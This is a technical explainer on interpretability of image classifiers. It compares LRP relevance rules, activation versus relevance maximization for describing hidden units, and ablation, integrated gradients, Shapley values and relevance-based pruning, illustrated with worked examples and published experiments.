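In the previous section, $h_1$ had zero relevance to output C because its two paths contributed 10 and −10. The weights alone caused this cancellation, so it holds for every input that keeps the later units active. In larger networks, whether paths cancel can depend on the other features in the input.

Switching off a unit can give relevance to an earlier unit that had none. Gibaru and Nyiri give an example in which an input reaches the output along three paths, whose weights multiply to 1, 1 and −2. While all three paths are open, the input's multiplier is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the input's relevance is zero at any activation. If the ReLU on the second path switches off, the multiplier becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and an activation of 5 then has a relevance of −5.

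Opposed paths also bring out how much the rules can disagree. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) discusses a network that computes the smaller of two inputs. One way to build it is

$$o = i_1 - \max(0,\; i_1 - i_2)$$

When $i_1 = 8$ and $i_2 = 3$, the ReLU outputs 5, and the network outputs 8 − 5 = 3. The basic rule gives $i_1$ a relevance of 0 (8 through its direct connection and −8 through the ReLU) and $i_2$ a relevance of 3. The positive-only rule gives the ReLU no relevance because it inhibits the output, so $i_1$ gets all 3 through its direct connection and $i_2$ gets 0.

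The 2017 paper proposes a different method, DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between the output and its value on a reference input. One of its rules, RevealCancel, measures the effect of the positive contributions twice, once without the negative contributions and once after adding them, and takes the average. It does the same for the negative contributions. When both inputs have a reference value of zero, RevealCancel assigns half the output to each.

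| | Relevance of $i_1$ (activation 8) | Relevance of $i_2$ (activation 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0 | 3 |
| Positive-only rule | 3 | 0 |
| RevealCancel | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each row adds up to the output, so conservation can't be used to choose between them. The output equals $i_2$ and would rise or fall with it, which favours the first row. But the output could not be 3 unless *both* inputs were at least 3, which favours the last. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) examines a similar disagreement between RevealCancel and DeepLIFT's other main rule, Rescale. It expands a layer's output into a sum of terms, some of which are products of several features, and finds that the two rules differ mainly in how they divide the terms that mix positive and negative features. Such a term depends on several features at once, so dividing it requires a convention.

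The positive-only rule avoids cancellation because it never creates relevance of the opposite sign. If the score is positive, every message is positive or zero, and no two messages can cancel. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* shows the effect with a network that computes the larger of two positive inputs. Each of its three hidden units passes half its activation to the output:

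$$p = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad q = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad s = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad f = \frac{p + q + s}{2}$$

With inputs 5 and 4.9, the output is 5. The basic rule gives the second input −2.45 along one path and 2.45 along another, which cancel, so the first input gets all 5 units of relevance and the second gets none. If the second input rises to 5.1, the relevances become 0 and 5.1. The positive-only rule gives 2.55 and 2.45 before the change and 2.5 and 2.6 after it. The basic rule thus assigns no relevance to an input that is almost as large as the larger one, and a small change in the input can switch which one gets all the relevance.

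### What holds under every rule

Achtibat and colleagues conclude from their two-feature unit that relevances "are not strictly correlated to activations", because relevances also depend on the relevance passed back from later layers and on how features interact there. All the LRP rules considered here depend on later layers in this way, since each divides up relevance that a later unit has already received.

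Under the basic, positive-only and alpha-beta rules, an input's share of relevance depends on its contribution, so a unit with a closed ReLU receives no relevance and passes none on. The flat rule divides relevance equally among all connected inputs, regardless of weights and activations, so an inactive unit can still receive some. When Achtibat and colleagues calculate relevance for a prediction, they use the flat rule in the first convolutional layer, where it affects the relevance of pixels but not that of hidden units. They also apply it through many layers, but only to find which part of the image a chosen unit can respond to.

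RevealCancel is a more serious exception. Take activations of 8 and 9 again, with *y* as the output and zero as the reference for both inputs. Adding $x_1$ raises *y* from 0 to 8 when $x_2$ is absent, but leaves *y* at 0 when $x_2$ is present. The score for $x_1$ is the average of these two changes, 4, and the score for $x_2$ is −4 by the same reasoning. These scores reflect the suppression that LRP misses. However, the 2017 paper acknowledges that if a value below the threshold is only noise, both scores should ideally be zero, as they are under the Rescale rule.

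The other effects depend on the rule. Without switching anything off, an active neighbour can change a unit's share under the positive-only and alpha-beta rules, but not under the basic rule. Opposed paths can cancel under the basic and alpha-beta rules, but not under the positive-only rule. A unit that only inhibits active later units gets zero relevance under the positive-only rule, however active it is. Under the basic rule, it gets non-zero relevance if those later units' relevance doesn't cancel.

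Achtibat and colleagues compared average activation with average relevance across the neurons of one channel in an intermediate layer of a ResNet, and found a correlation of 0.11. For a single strongly active neuron, compared across different inputs, the correlation was 0.55. Their equation for the two-feature unit uses the basic rule, but their experiments used the positive-only rule for most convolutional layers. The low correlations may therefore come partly from units that switch off and partly from the way the positive-only rule shares relevance among active neighbours, and we can't tell these causes apart from the two figures alone.

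## Describing a unit by what activates it or by what it is used for

To find out what a hidden unit in a trained network responds to, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what those inputs have in common. If the eight photographs that most activate a unit all show keyboards, they might call the unit a keyboard detector. They can also choose inputs by relevance, taking those in which the unit contributes most to an output. The two methods can select different inputs and so lead to different descriptions of the same unit.

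### Activation maximization

Activation maximization looks for the input $x^\star$ that gives unit *i* its highest activation:

$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \, a_i(x)$$

One can search for images that strongly activate a unit among all possible images or in a fixed collection of real ones. Searching all possible images usually means starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the unit's activation. This is called feature visualization or feature synthesis. The earliest work that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites for it is a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues.

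An unrestricted search tends to produce images that activate the unit strongly but that people can't make sense of. Much of the later work therefore restricted the search. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) lists several of these restrictions. Some methods penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the image during the search, or require it to keep activating the unit after being shifted or rotated. In 2017, Olah and colleagues built the image out of wave patterns instead of separate pixels. A 2023 method called MACO fixes the strength of each wave at the value found in a typical photograph and adjusts only the wave's phase. Other researchers search using a second network that has learned to generate natural images. The resulting images look more realistic, but it is unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator.

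Achtibat and colleagues use real images, partly because earlier user studies found that people have more trouble interpreting synthetic ones. They run every image in a dataset through the network, sort the images by the unit's activation and keep the first 8 or 32. For a convolutional channel, they rank the images by either the sum or the maximum of the activations $a_p$ at its positions *p*:

$$T_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_p a_p(x), \qquad T_{\max}(x) = \max_p a_p(x)$$

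The sum favours patterns that fill much of the picture, such as water, while the maximum can find a small object in one corner.

Activation maximization has the advantage over relevance that it requires no choice of output or propagation rule. For each image, a unit in a 1,000-class classifier has one activation but 1,000 relevance scores, each of which can change with the rule. Activation maximization also needs no backward pass, though this saves little time on an image network of moderate size. Achtibat and colleagues needed less than half an hour on a single graphics processor to run 50,000 images forwards and backwards through VGG-16 and rank them for every channel in its 13 convolutional layers.

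Activation also has the advantage of showing what a unit detects even when the model does not use that unit. If someone trains new later layers for another task, descriptions based on activation still hold, but those based on relevance have to be worked out again. Activation maximization can also find images in which a unit's feature switches off a later unit completely, which a search by relevance can miss.

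*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) represents each unit by the image regions that push its activation above a fixed threshold, then automatically generates a verbal description of those regions. The paper acknowledges that the regions don't fully characterise what the unit does in the network, but notes that earlier researchers had obtained useful information from them alone.

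One objection to activation maximization is that the examples show only a correlation. If most photographs of birds' beaks also contain grass, the top images for a beak detector will contain grass too, and the ranking won't show which of the two the unit detects. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* raises this objection and adds that a biased dataset can produce misleading explanations even when all the images are real.

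The images that activate a unit most strongly may also be unusual. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) report that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs behind its lower activations are often very different, and the top examples don't reliably predict them. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron as a weighted combination of several concepts, and test the description by how well it predicts activations on new inputs. Their finding is a reason not to rely only on a unit's strongest activations, but it isn't a reason to stop describing units by what activates them.

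### Relevance maximization

Achtibat and colleagues proposed relevance maximization as a complement to activation maximization. It sorts the images by the channel's relevance to an output *y*:

$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_p R_p(x \mid y), \qquad T^{\text{rel}}_{\max}(x) = \max_p R_p(x \mid y)$$

They say it answers the question "How, and for which samples, does the model use the neuron in practice?" For instance, a unit that detects apples might respond to green apples, red apples and apples cut in half. The classifier may depend on only some of these responses, and the activations don't show which. Xiong and colleagues use the path framework described earlier to express the same search as finding the input with the highest joint relevance of the unit and the output.

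A unit's relevance is its activation times its multiplier, so the two rankings can differ only if the multiplier varies between images. Suppose a unit has activations of 10, 6 and 4 on three images. If its multiplier is 0.5 for all three, its relevances are 5, 3 and 2, and the order stays the same. If the multipliers are 0.1, 0.5 and −0.5, the relevances are 1, 3 and −2, and the second image ranks first.

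The multiplier can vary with the other features in the image and with the chosen output. Standard relevance maximization explains each image for its own class, so it scores an ambulance for "ambulance" and an alligator for "alligator". Some of the difference between the two sets of examples can therefore arise because the classes give the unit different weights, without any interaction between features.

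One can avoid this by choosing one class and calculating the unit's relevance to it for every image. Achtibat and colleagues do this for two filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. When the examples are not restricted to a class, those for filter 457 show many kinds of objects. The filter is most relevant to the classes "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", whose examples show red berries, red stripes and the red growths on a hen's head. For filter 209, the classes are "thimble", "limpkin" (a wading bird) and "chain mail", and the examples share a texture of regular dots.

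Sorting the most activating images by their labels gives a similar arrangement, but it assumes that a unit's strong response to a picture of a laptop supports the class "laptop". The unit may be responding to something else in the picture, or its activity may count against the class, as filter 357's did for the remote control.

Relevance maximization also favours images that the model classifies with high confidence, because the backward calculation starts from the output score. Suppose all the relevance in a layer is positive, and a unit gets 10% of it on an image with a score of 20 and 20% on an image with a score of 8. The unit's relevance is 2 on the first image and 1.6 on the second, so the first ranks higher even though the unit's share is smaller.

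To correct for this, one can divide each relevance by the sum of the absolute relevances in its layer. Achtibat and colleagues tried this on a bird classifier after adding general ImageNet photographs to the images being ranked. Before the correction, the top examples came mostly from the bird photographs used to train the classifier. The correction brought in more of the general photographs, which made it easier to see what the examples had in common. But it also removes a useful filter, since a low score can mean the model has failed to recognise the image.

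Neither version works well for a unit that mainly provides evidence against classes. The search returns the images with the highest relevance, which are the few where the unit counts in favour of a class. Finding the images where it counts against a class would also require looking at the bottom of the ranking.

### How far the two rankings agree

The correlations of 0.11 and 0.55 mentioned earlier measure different things. The lower one compares positions within a single channel, not units that detect different things. It means the places where the channel's filter is most active on average are mostly not the places where it is most relevant. This may be because the object to be classified usually sits near the middle of a photograph, so activity near the edges counts for less, but Achtibat and colleagues don't test this.

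The second correlation (0.547) is more useful for choosing example images, because it compares one strongly active neuron across many inputs. If it is an ordinary linear correlation, activation accounts for about 30% of the variance in that neuron's relevance ($0.547^2 \approx 0.30$). This is a considerable share, as expected when activation is a factor in relevance, but the images could still rank quite differently by activation than by relevance.

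The two figures cover one channel and one neuron in one layer of one network. They show that a unit's activation and relevance can differ in a trained network, but not how much they differ in a typical unit. A different layer or propagation rule might give quite different results.

Achtibat and colleagues measured how many images the activation-based and relevance-based example sets had in common for the channels in every convolutional layer of VGG-16, using sets of 8 and of 32 images. The average overlap was below 0.3, where 1 means identical sets. The sets were more alike when both methods used the sum than when both used the maximum.

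This measure probably exaggerates how much the descriptions differ, because it counts only identical images as matches, not different images with the same content. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a unit in an early layer that detects red stripes. Nearly every photograph has a small patch with red stripes, so two searches could return completely different photographs that would lead a viewer to the same description. The problem is smaller in later layers, where a unit might detect trumpets. Far fewer photographs contain trumpets, so two searches are more likely to return the same ones.

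### Channels with different descriptions

To find out whether the descriptions really differ, one has to look at the images. Achtibat and colleagues discuss several channels in detail, including these four:

| Channel | Network | Most activating images | Most relevant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | VGG-16, late layer | Brightly coloured cars, bananas, artichokes | Alligators, crocodiles, limousines |
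| 361 | VGG-16 variant, later middle layer | Thin white lines, as in spider webs and whiskers | Mostly written characters |
| 55 | ResNet34 for birds, first layer | Green areas | Yellow areas |
| 38 | ResNet34 for birds, first layer | Green areas | Green areas |

Channel 350 responds to both cars and coarse patterns. Of the ten classes that activate it most on average, eight are vehicles, such as "ambulance" and "fire truck", and the other two are "banana" and "artichoke". It is most relevant for the classes "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", whose pictures are mostly grey, while the most activating pictures have intense colours. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network uses the channel's response to patterns mainly for reptiles. Bananas and artichokes have a scale-like structure, and their strong colours raise the activation above what reptiles produce.

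On the alligator photograph where channel 350 is most relevant, it ranks second in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. On the ambulance photograph that activates it most, it ranks 27th, with 0.8%. The high rank on the alligator is expected, since the method picked that photograph for the channel's high relevance. The ambulance is more informative because it shows that the channel can have little relevance even when its activation is highest.

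Achtibat and colleagues take this to mean that the channel makes no significant contribution to the ambulance decision, which may be too strong. The layer has 512 channels, so the average share is about 0.2%, and channel 350 has four times that. Their supporting experiment, which removed filters from the network, averaged over 250 photographs and used other layers, so it doesn't test this channel on this image. The relevance-based examples also include limousines, so vehicles are part of what the channel is used for as well as what it detects. The two descriptions differ mainly in colour and in what the coarse pattern is for.

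Both descriptions are correct for channel 361. It responds to thin white lines, which the network often uses to recognise lettering. Achtibat and colleagues came across it when they explained the network's output for a photograph of a safe. Much of the relevance was on a watermark across the middle, where channel 361 was one of the most relevant channels. They then searched for other classes in which the channel was relevant and found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The network had learned to use the watermark as evidence for all these classes.

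This is a good practical argument for looking at relevance, because a viewer who saw only webs and whiskers would have little reason to suspect that the network was using watermarks. But the same search showed that the channel also helps to recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider web by its threads. The activation-based description, "thin white lines", is more general than "written characters" because it covers all these uses instead of only one, but it is less helpful for finding the fault.

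The two colour filters are the easiest to check, because first-layer weights apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Both filters have large positive weights for green. Filter 38 also has a strong negative weight for red, while filter 55 has a negative weight for blue. Yellow pixels combine red and green, so they strongly activate filter 55 but not filter 38. In an image of a bird with green and yellow parts, both activation maps are strong on the green areas, but relevance is highest on a green patch for filter 38 and on a yellow patch for filter 55.

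In this case, activations alone could have revealed the difference. Achtibat and colleagues fed the filters patches of uniform colour and found that adding red to green sharply lowered the activation of filter 38 but barely changed that of filter 55. This difference wasn't visible in the top images because pure green activates both filters strongly, which fits Oikarinen and Weng's argument that the highest activations give too narrow a picture of a unit. But the patches show only that filter 55 can detect yellow, and relevance is needed to show that the bird classifier uses this ability.

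Achtibat and colleagues chose these channels to illustrate differences and don't report how many others would look the same under both methods, so these cases can't show how often activation misleads. In places they present relevance as an improvement on a "decade-old practice", but in their detailed comparison they recommend looking at both sets of examples, since each gives a different perspective on the unit. The cases better support using both, because the activation-based description of what the unit detects isn't false in any of them.

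### Sum or maximum

Activation maximization can also select different images for the same channel, depending on how one combines the activations at its positions. Achtibat and colleagues show this with two channels of VGG-16. For one of them, channel 323 in the last convolutional layer, ranking images by the sum of activations gives underwater and other maritime scenes, while ranking by the maximum gives mostly dogs' legs with long fur. The channel is most relevant to classes such as "scuba diver" and "tiger shark", so here the sum better indicates how the network uses it.

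For channel 126 in the layer before, the maximum works better. It gives bow ties and neckties, which fit the classes for which the channel is most relevant, including "bow tie", "suit" and "military uniform". The sum gives round shapes and the colour orange. Water covers more of a picture than a bow tie does, but one can't use a feature's size to choose between the maximum and the sum before knowing what the feature is.

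Relevance maximization selected maritime scenes for channel 323 and images of ties for channel 126, whether it used the sum or the maximum. Across VGG-16, the sum and the maximum also had more selected images in common when applied to relevance than when applied to activation. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that relevance is more robust, because it selects images that the model uses.

Part of this robustness may have a simpler cause, which is that relevance maximization effectively chooses from a smaller group of images, those that the model classifies confidently and in which the unit helped. Two random sets of 8 images overlap by 16% on average when drawn from the same 50 images, but by only 0.16% when drawn from 5,000. A smaller pool thus makes two searches agree more often even if neither gives a better description. For channels 323 and 126, though, the different sets do show different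 things, and the relevance-based ones match the classes that depend on the channel.

### Testing the examples on people

Descriptions of units are meant for people, so it matters which kind of example helps them more. A user study by Achtibat and colleagues doesn't answer this question. They trained two versions of VGG-16 on photographs. For one version, a thick black border appeared in only 30 of the classes, so the network learned to use it as a clue. For the other, the border appeared in every class and was of little use. Cropping out the border lowered the class score by 31.2% on average in the first network and by 0.3% in the second.

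They then recruited 125 people online and divided them into five groups of 25, each of which saw explanations made by a different method. Each participant saw 14 explanations, half from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Four of the groups saw only heat maps of the input image. The fifth saw the four most relevant channels with a heat map for each, relevance-based example images and a short verbal label.

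The fifth group gave the right answer 80.9% of the time. The best heat-map group, which used a method called Grad-CAM, reached 63.7%, and the group with ordinary LRP heat maps reached 56.6%. Guessing would give 50%. But the fifth group rated its explanations as the least clear, at 64.1% against 71.8% for the LRP heat maps.

The result shows that breaking an explanation down by channel can help people spot a shortcut. It does not show whether relevance-based examples are better than activation-based ones, because no group saw activation-based examples. It is also unclear how much the examples contributed to the result, because the fifth group also had separate heat maps and verbal labels, which the researchers had edited where they thought it necessary. A label that mentioned a border or a frame might have been enough by itself to reveal the answer. A direct test would change only the rule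 that selects the example images.

*Support or Magnitude?* (2026) compares activation with relevance as ways to rank candidate training examples for a language model. One of its baseline methods uses the probability that neurons are active on an example, another uses gradients, and its own methods use the relevance of the neurons. Each method scores a whole training example rather than a single unit, so even a clear advantage for relevance wouldn't show that relevance selects better examples for explaining what a unit does.

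### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine activation and relevance is to choose units by their relevance and describe them by what activates them. For several ImageNet classes, Görgün and colleagues use LRP to find the three most relevant channels in the last hidden layer, then generate a picture of what each channel detects. The pictures for "zebra" show stripes and fur texture, while those for "pineapple" show groups of fruit. Görgün and colleagues consider the groups of fruit a sign of overfitting, since many of the training photographs for that class show pineapples among other fruit.

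The method, VITAL, also uses relevance in generating the pictures. It starts with 50 patches from real photographs that strongly activate the unit and records how the activations in earlier layers are distributed. It then adjusts an artificial image until its activations have a similar distribution, rather than making the unit's activation as high as possible. It compares the two distributions by sorting both lists of values and matching them by rank. An image that repeats the same pattern everywhere would contain too many high values, so the method avoids the repetition that often spoils other visualizations.

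However, the real patches can contain features that have nothing to do with the unit. Görgün and colleagues show this for a unit in ResNet-50 that detects ears. In the block of layers before it, one unit is active on the ears in the photographs and another is active on the background. LRP, started from the ear detector, gives relevance only to the first. So VITAL multiplies each earlier activation by its relevance to the ear detector before it compares the distributions, and the background largely disappears from the generated picture. (Since LRP relevance already contains the activation as a factor, this product counts the activation twice.)

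VITAL addresses the objection that strongly activating images contain features that are only correlated with the unit's activity. It starts from the unit and identifies which earlier features contributed to its activation, whereas relevance maximization starts from a class and measures how much the unit contributes to it. VITAL would therefore produce a clear picture even for a unit that no class uses. It gives a better account of what a unit detects, but doesn't show what the network uses it for.

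Görgün and colleagues compared their generated pictures of hidden units with the real photographs that activate those units most. Across 90 units, they calculated a score that equals 0.5 if the generated pictures activate the unit about as strongly as the top 50 photographs do. VITAL scored 0.56, MACO 0.26 and the older method based on wave patterns 0.31. In a study, 58 participants also found that VITAL's pictures resembled the top photographs more closely than MACO's did. Both tests use activation as the standard, so they can't show whether relevance describes a unit better than activation does. They also don't isolate the benefit of weighting by relevance, because VITAL also differs from the other methods by matching distributions.

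Relevance has its clearest effect when VITAL generates a picture of a whole class. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, adding relevance to the class output reduces the picture to the cap and the colour of the spores, which the classifier apparently depends on. People also recognise a mushroom by parts such as its stem. Görgün and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between the picture made without relevance, which is easier for people to interpret, and the one made with it, which is more faithful to how the network decides.

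## Removing units to test what activation and relevance say

One can calculate activation and relevance while leaving the network as it is. Ablation changes the network. It overwrites a unit's activation, runs the later layers again and measures how far the output moves. If $v$ is the value written in place of the activation $a_i$, the effect is

$$E_i = f(x) - f(x;\; a_i := v)$$

A positive effect means that the unit was raising the output, and a negative effect means that it was lowering it.

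### What to put in the unit's place

No activation value means "this unit is missing", so the experimenter has to choose $v$. Zero ablation sets $v$ to zero, mean ablation sets it to the unit's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to the unit's activation on another input.

The choice of replacement value can change both the size and the sign of the measured effect. In the network from earlier, $h_1$ has activation 10 and a multiplier of 0.5 for output A, so replacing its activation changes A by 0.5 times the change in activation. Setting it to zero lowers A by 5, which equals its relevance. If its average activation is 9, mean ablation lowers A by only 0.5. If its activation on some other input is 14, resample ablation with that value raises A by 2.

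*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on language models, splits a component's output into its mean and its variation around that mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A unit that is strongly active on every input can therefore have high relevance and almost no effect under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because relevance includes the mean's contribution and mean ablation measures only the effect of the variation.

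Another problem with zero ablation is that, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, adds that setting a unit to zero usually creates a combination of activations that no input could produce. He instead changes the input so that the chosen unit's activation gradually falls, and lets all the other units change with it. This keeps the network in states it can reach, but the measured change no longer comes from that unit alone. He has tried this method only on very small networks that sort points into the four quadrants of a plane.

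*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts different ablations on one scale, using pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers. A dose of +1 leaves a component at its normal value, −1 gives it the value from the opposite prompt, and 0 is the midpoint between the two. Zero and mean ablation correspond to different doses on different prompts, so the same ablation removes more of the signal on some prompts than on others.

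The choice of ablation matters most when one removes nearly all the components. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the components they had identified in a language model, the three kinds of ablation agreed to within seven percentage points. When they kept only those components and replaced all the others, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Zeros preserve the prediction more often because they also delete every component that was suppressing it.

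The choice of replacement values also affects which attribution method looks best. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well with values taken from another input did much worse under zero ablation.

### A unit that holds another unit off

Zero ablation is the natural comparison for relevance because both use zero as the baseline. In the earlier ReLU example, the output is $y = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$.

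At $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 7$, $y$ is 1 and the basic rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 8, but removing $x_1$ lowers $y$ only from 1 to 0. The relevance of 8 is how much $y$ would fall if it kept falling at its current rate until $x_1$ reached zero, but the ReLU prevents $y$ from going below 0. For $x_2$ the two measures agree, since its relevance is −7 and removing it raises $y$ by 7.

The positive-only rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 1, which matches the ablation, but it gives $x_2$ zero. Even for $x_1$, the match doesn't always hold. With the third input from the earlier example, removing $x_1$ lowers $y$ by 8, but the rule gives it a relevance of only 4.5.

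At $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 9$, the relevance of $x_2$ is zero, although removing $x_2$ raises $y$ from 0 to 8. Someone who looked only at relevance to find out why a network had failed to recognise a dog could therefore overlook the unit responsible.

### Redundant units

Ablation has a blind spot of its own. Consider two units that feed

$$y = s - \max(0,\, s - 1), \qquad s = a_1 + a_2$$

For positive $s$, $y$ is the smaller of $s$ and 1. If $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, then $s = 2$, the ReLU outputs 1, and $y = 1$. Removing either unit lowers $s$ to 1, but $y$ is still 1, so each unit has a single-ablation effect of zero. Removing both lowers $y$ to 0.

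The basic rule also gives each unit zero. Each gets 1 through its direct connection to $y$. The ReLU subtracts 1 from the output, so it has a relevance of −1. Its total input is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so it passes $\frac{1}{1} \times (-1) = -1$ to each unit, which cancels the 1. The whole output of 1 ends up credited to the bias inside the ReLU. (The positive-only rule gives the ReLU nothing and each unit 0.5.)

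A third unit with an activation of 1 but no connection to $y$ would have zero gradient, zero relevance under the basic rule and zero single-ablation effect, just like $a_1$ and $a_2$. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, while the network is intact, a unit that can take over from others can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a unit that does nothing. So low relevance does not prove that a unit is unused, and neither does finding no effect when that unit alone is removed.

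### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Two other methods do give credit to $a_1$ and $a_2$. Integrated gradients scale the activations up from a baseline $a'$ to their actual values and average the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (a_i - a'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $s$ rises from 0 to 2, the gradient with respect to each unit is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each unit gets 0.5.

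Shapley values, which come from game theory, are computed by switching the units on one at a time and averaging each unit's effect on the output over all possible orders. Whichever of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is switched on first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again gets 0.5.

The table compares these methods with single ablation, always measuring from zero.

| Unit | Basic rule | Single ablation | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
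|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ at (8, 7) | 8 | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| $x_2$ at (8, 7) | −7 | −7 | −7 | −3.5 |
| $x_1$ at (8, 9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $x_2$ at (8, 9) | 0 | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$, each | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients solve the redundancy problem but not the suppression problem. At (8, 9), $y$ stays at 0 along the whole path, so the average gradient is also 0. Shapley values solve both problems, and at (8, 9) they match the earlier RevealCancel scores. However, they give $x_1$ a score of 4 even though the output is 0 and removing $x_1$ doesn't change it.

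Shapley values also take a lot of computation to calculate. A layer with 512 channels has $2^{512}$ subsets, so one has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes one such method, Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley, which scores neurons using zero ablation.

Integrated gradients take much less computation, but applying them to hidden units requires choosing a path. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes two options. One is to scale the hidden activations directly, as in the formula above, which can produce the sort of unreachable states that Bleher objects to. The other is to scale the input image and follow how the hidden units change in response. This avoids those states, although training rarely includes half-faded images.

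### Removing the most relevant filters

These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Achtibat and colleagues tested relevance in trained networks by setting filters to zero.

For the photograph of a safe with a watermark, they switched off the 20 filters with the most relevance in the watermark region, one after another. The network's confidence in "safe" declined, but they conclude that these filters help the prediction without being decisive, because the network can also recognise the safe by other features. In a similar test on a picture of a surfer, the network was using bare skin as evidence for "swimming trunks", and switching off the filters for skin quickly lowered its confidence. In both tests, each on a single image, the relevance maps had correctly identified a questionable clue, but only switching off the filters showed how much the prediction depended on it.

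Achtibat and colleagues also altered activations without removing them. A VGG-16 trained to diagnose skin lesions had learned to respond to the colourful plasters in many of the photographs. They copied the activations for a plaster into the network's processing of 160 images that didn't have one. On average, the score for a benign mole rose the most, and the channels for plasters gained relevance. When they replaced the plaster with ordinary skin in 25 other images, both changes reversed. This is good evidence that relevance tracked something the network used. Because the inserted values came from real images, the result doesn't depend on zero being a sensible replacement.

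Their largest test covered 250 randomly chosen images that VGG-16 classified with a confidence above 50%. For each image, they ranked the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer by relevance and set them to zero in that order, starting with the most relevant:

| Fall in confidence | Filters removed, most relevant first | Filters that hold the same share of positive relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14 | 58 |
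| 90% | 16 | 74 |
| 95% | 20 | 100 |

So a few filters account for most of each prediction, and we can identify them by their relevance. Removing them lowers the confidence by more than their share of the relevance, perhaps partly because the filters with negative relevance still count against the class, with fewer positive ones left to offset them.

In the reverse order, Achtibat and colleagues could remove 508 filters before the confidence fell below 15% of its original value. This is less impressive than it sounds. Removing the lowest-ranked filters first means starting with those that oppose the class, which usually raises the confidence. As in the language-model experiment above, the few filters that remain have no opposition left, so their success doesn't show that the other 508 were idle in the intact network. (Achtibat and colleagues estimate that about 300 were, on average.)

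The test ranked the filters only by relevance, so it can't show whether ranking them by activation would have done worse. Because activation is a factor in relevance, an activation ranking would presumably find some of the same filters.

Whole layers can also have little relevance. In a ResNet34, shortcut connections let information skip layers. One layer held about 52% of the relevance on average, and removing its channels strongly affected the output. Another held about 0.6%, and removing all of its channels left the network with more than 80% of its original confidence.

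### Pruning by relevance

Engineers remove units to make networks smaller and faster. In *Pruning by Explaining* (2019), Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues made early use of relevance to choose which units to remove. They calculated each filter's relevance on a set of reference images with the positive-only rule, removed the least relevant filters, and repeated the process.

They compared this with ranking units by the size of their weights, by their gradients, and by a first-order estimate of how much removing each unit would change the network's error. They tested the rankings in transfer learning, which adapts a network trained on a large collection of images to a narrower task. Ranking by relevance worked as well as the alternatives or better when they retrained the network after each round of pruning, and clearly better on all the datasets they used when the new task had too few images for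 retraining.

The comparison doesn't include ranking by activation. The closest method is pruning by weight size, which is based on the assumption that filters with small weights produce weak activations. This method doesn't account for anything that happens after the filter, so it isn't surprising that pruning by relevance works better when the narrower task needs only some of the original outputs.

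Recalculating relevance after each round of removal also protects against deleting redundant units together. Under the basic rule, removing every unit with zero relevance at once would delete both $a_1$ and $a_2$ and lose the output. Removing only $a_1$ raises the relevance of $a_2$ from 0 to 1, so the next round would keep it.

Later researchers used relevance to choose which parts of a network to store at lower numerical precision, according to *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026). But a good pruning result only indirectly supports relevance as a description of single units. It shows that a network can do without the lowest-ranked units, though the ranking could still contain many mistakes about the others.

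### Comparing contributions with activations

Melander and colleagues compared activation and contribution directly, which the earlier tests did not. They used integrated gradients with 10 steps to calculate how much every channel in selected blocks of ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score, for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer they examined, meaning that many channels were active on a typical image but few contributed much to the output. Some highly active units contributed negatively to the class score.

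Channels often work in groups, so Melander and colleagues trained a second network (a sparse autoencoder) to break the contributions down into what they call modes, which are sets of channels that tend to contribute together. They did the same with the activations. For each of the 1,000 classes, they picked the mode whose strength best matched the presence of that class, removed its most heavily weighted channels, and measured accuracy on that class and on another class chosen at random.

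Contribution modes selected channels more precisely. Fewer channels had to be removed to stop the network from recognizing the target class, and contribution modes also did better in the reverse test, which kept only the selected channels. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy for that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

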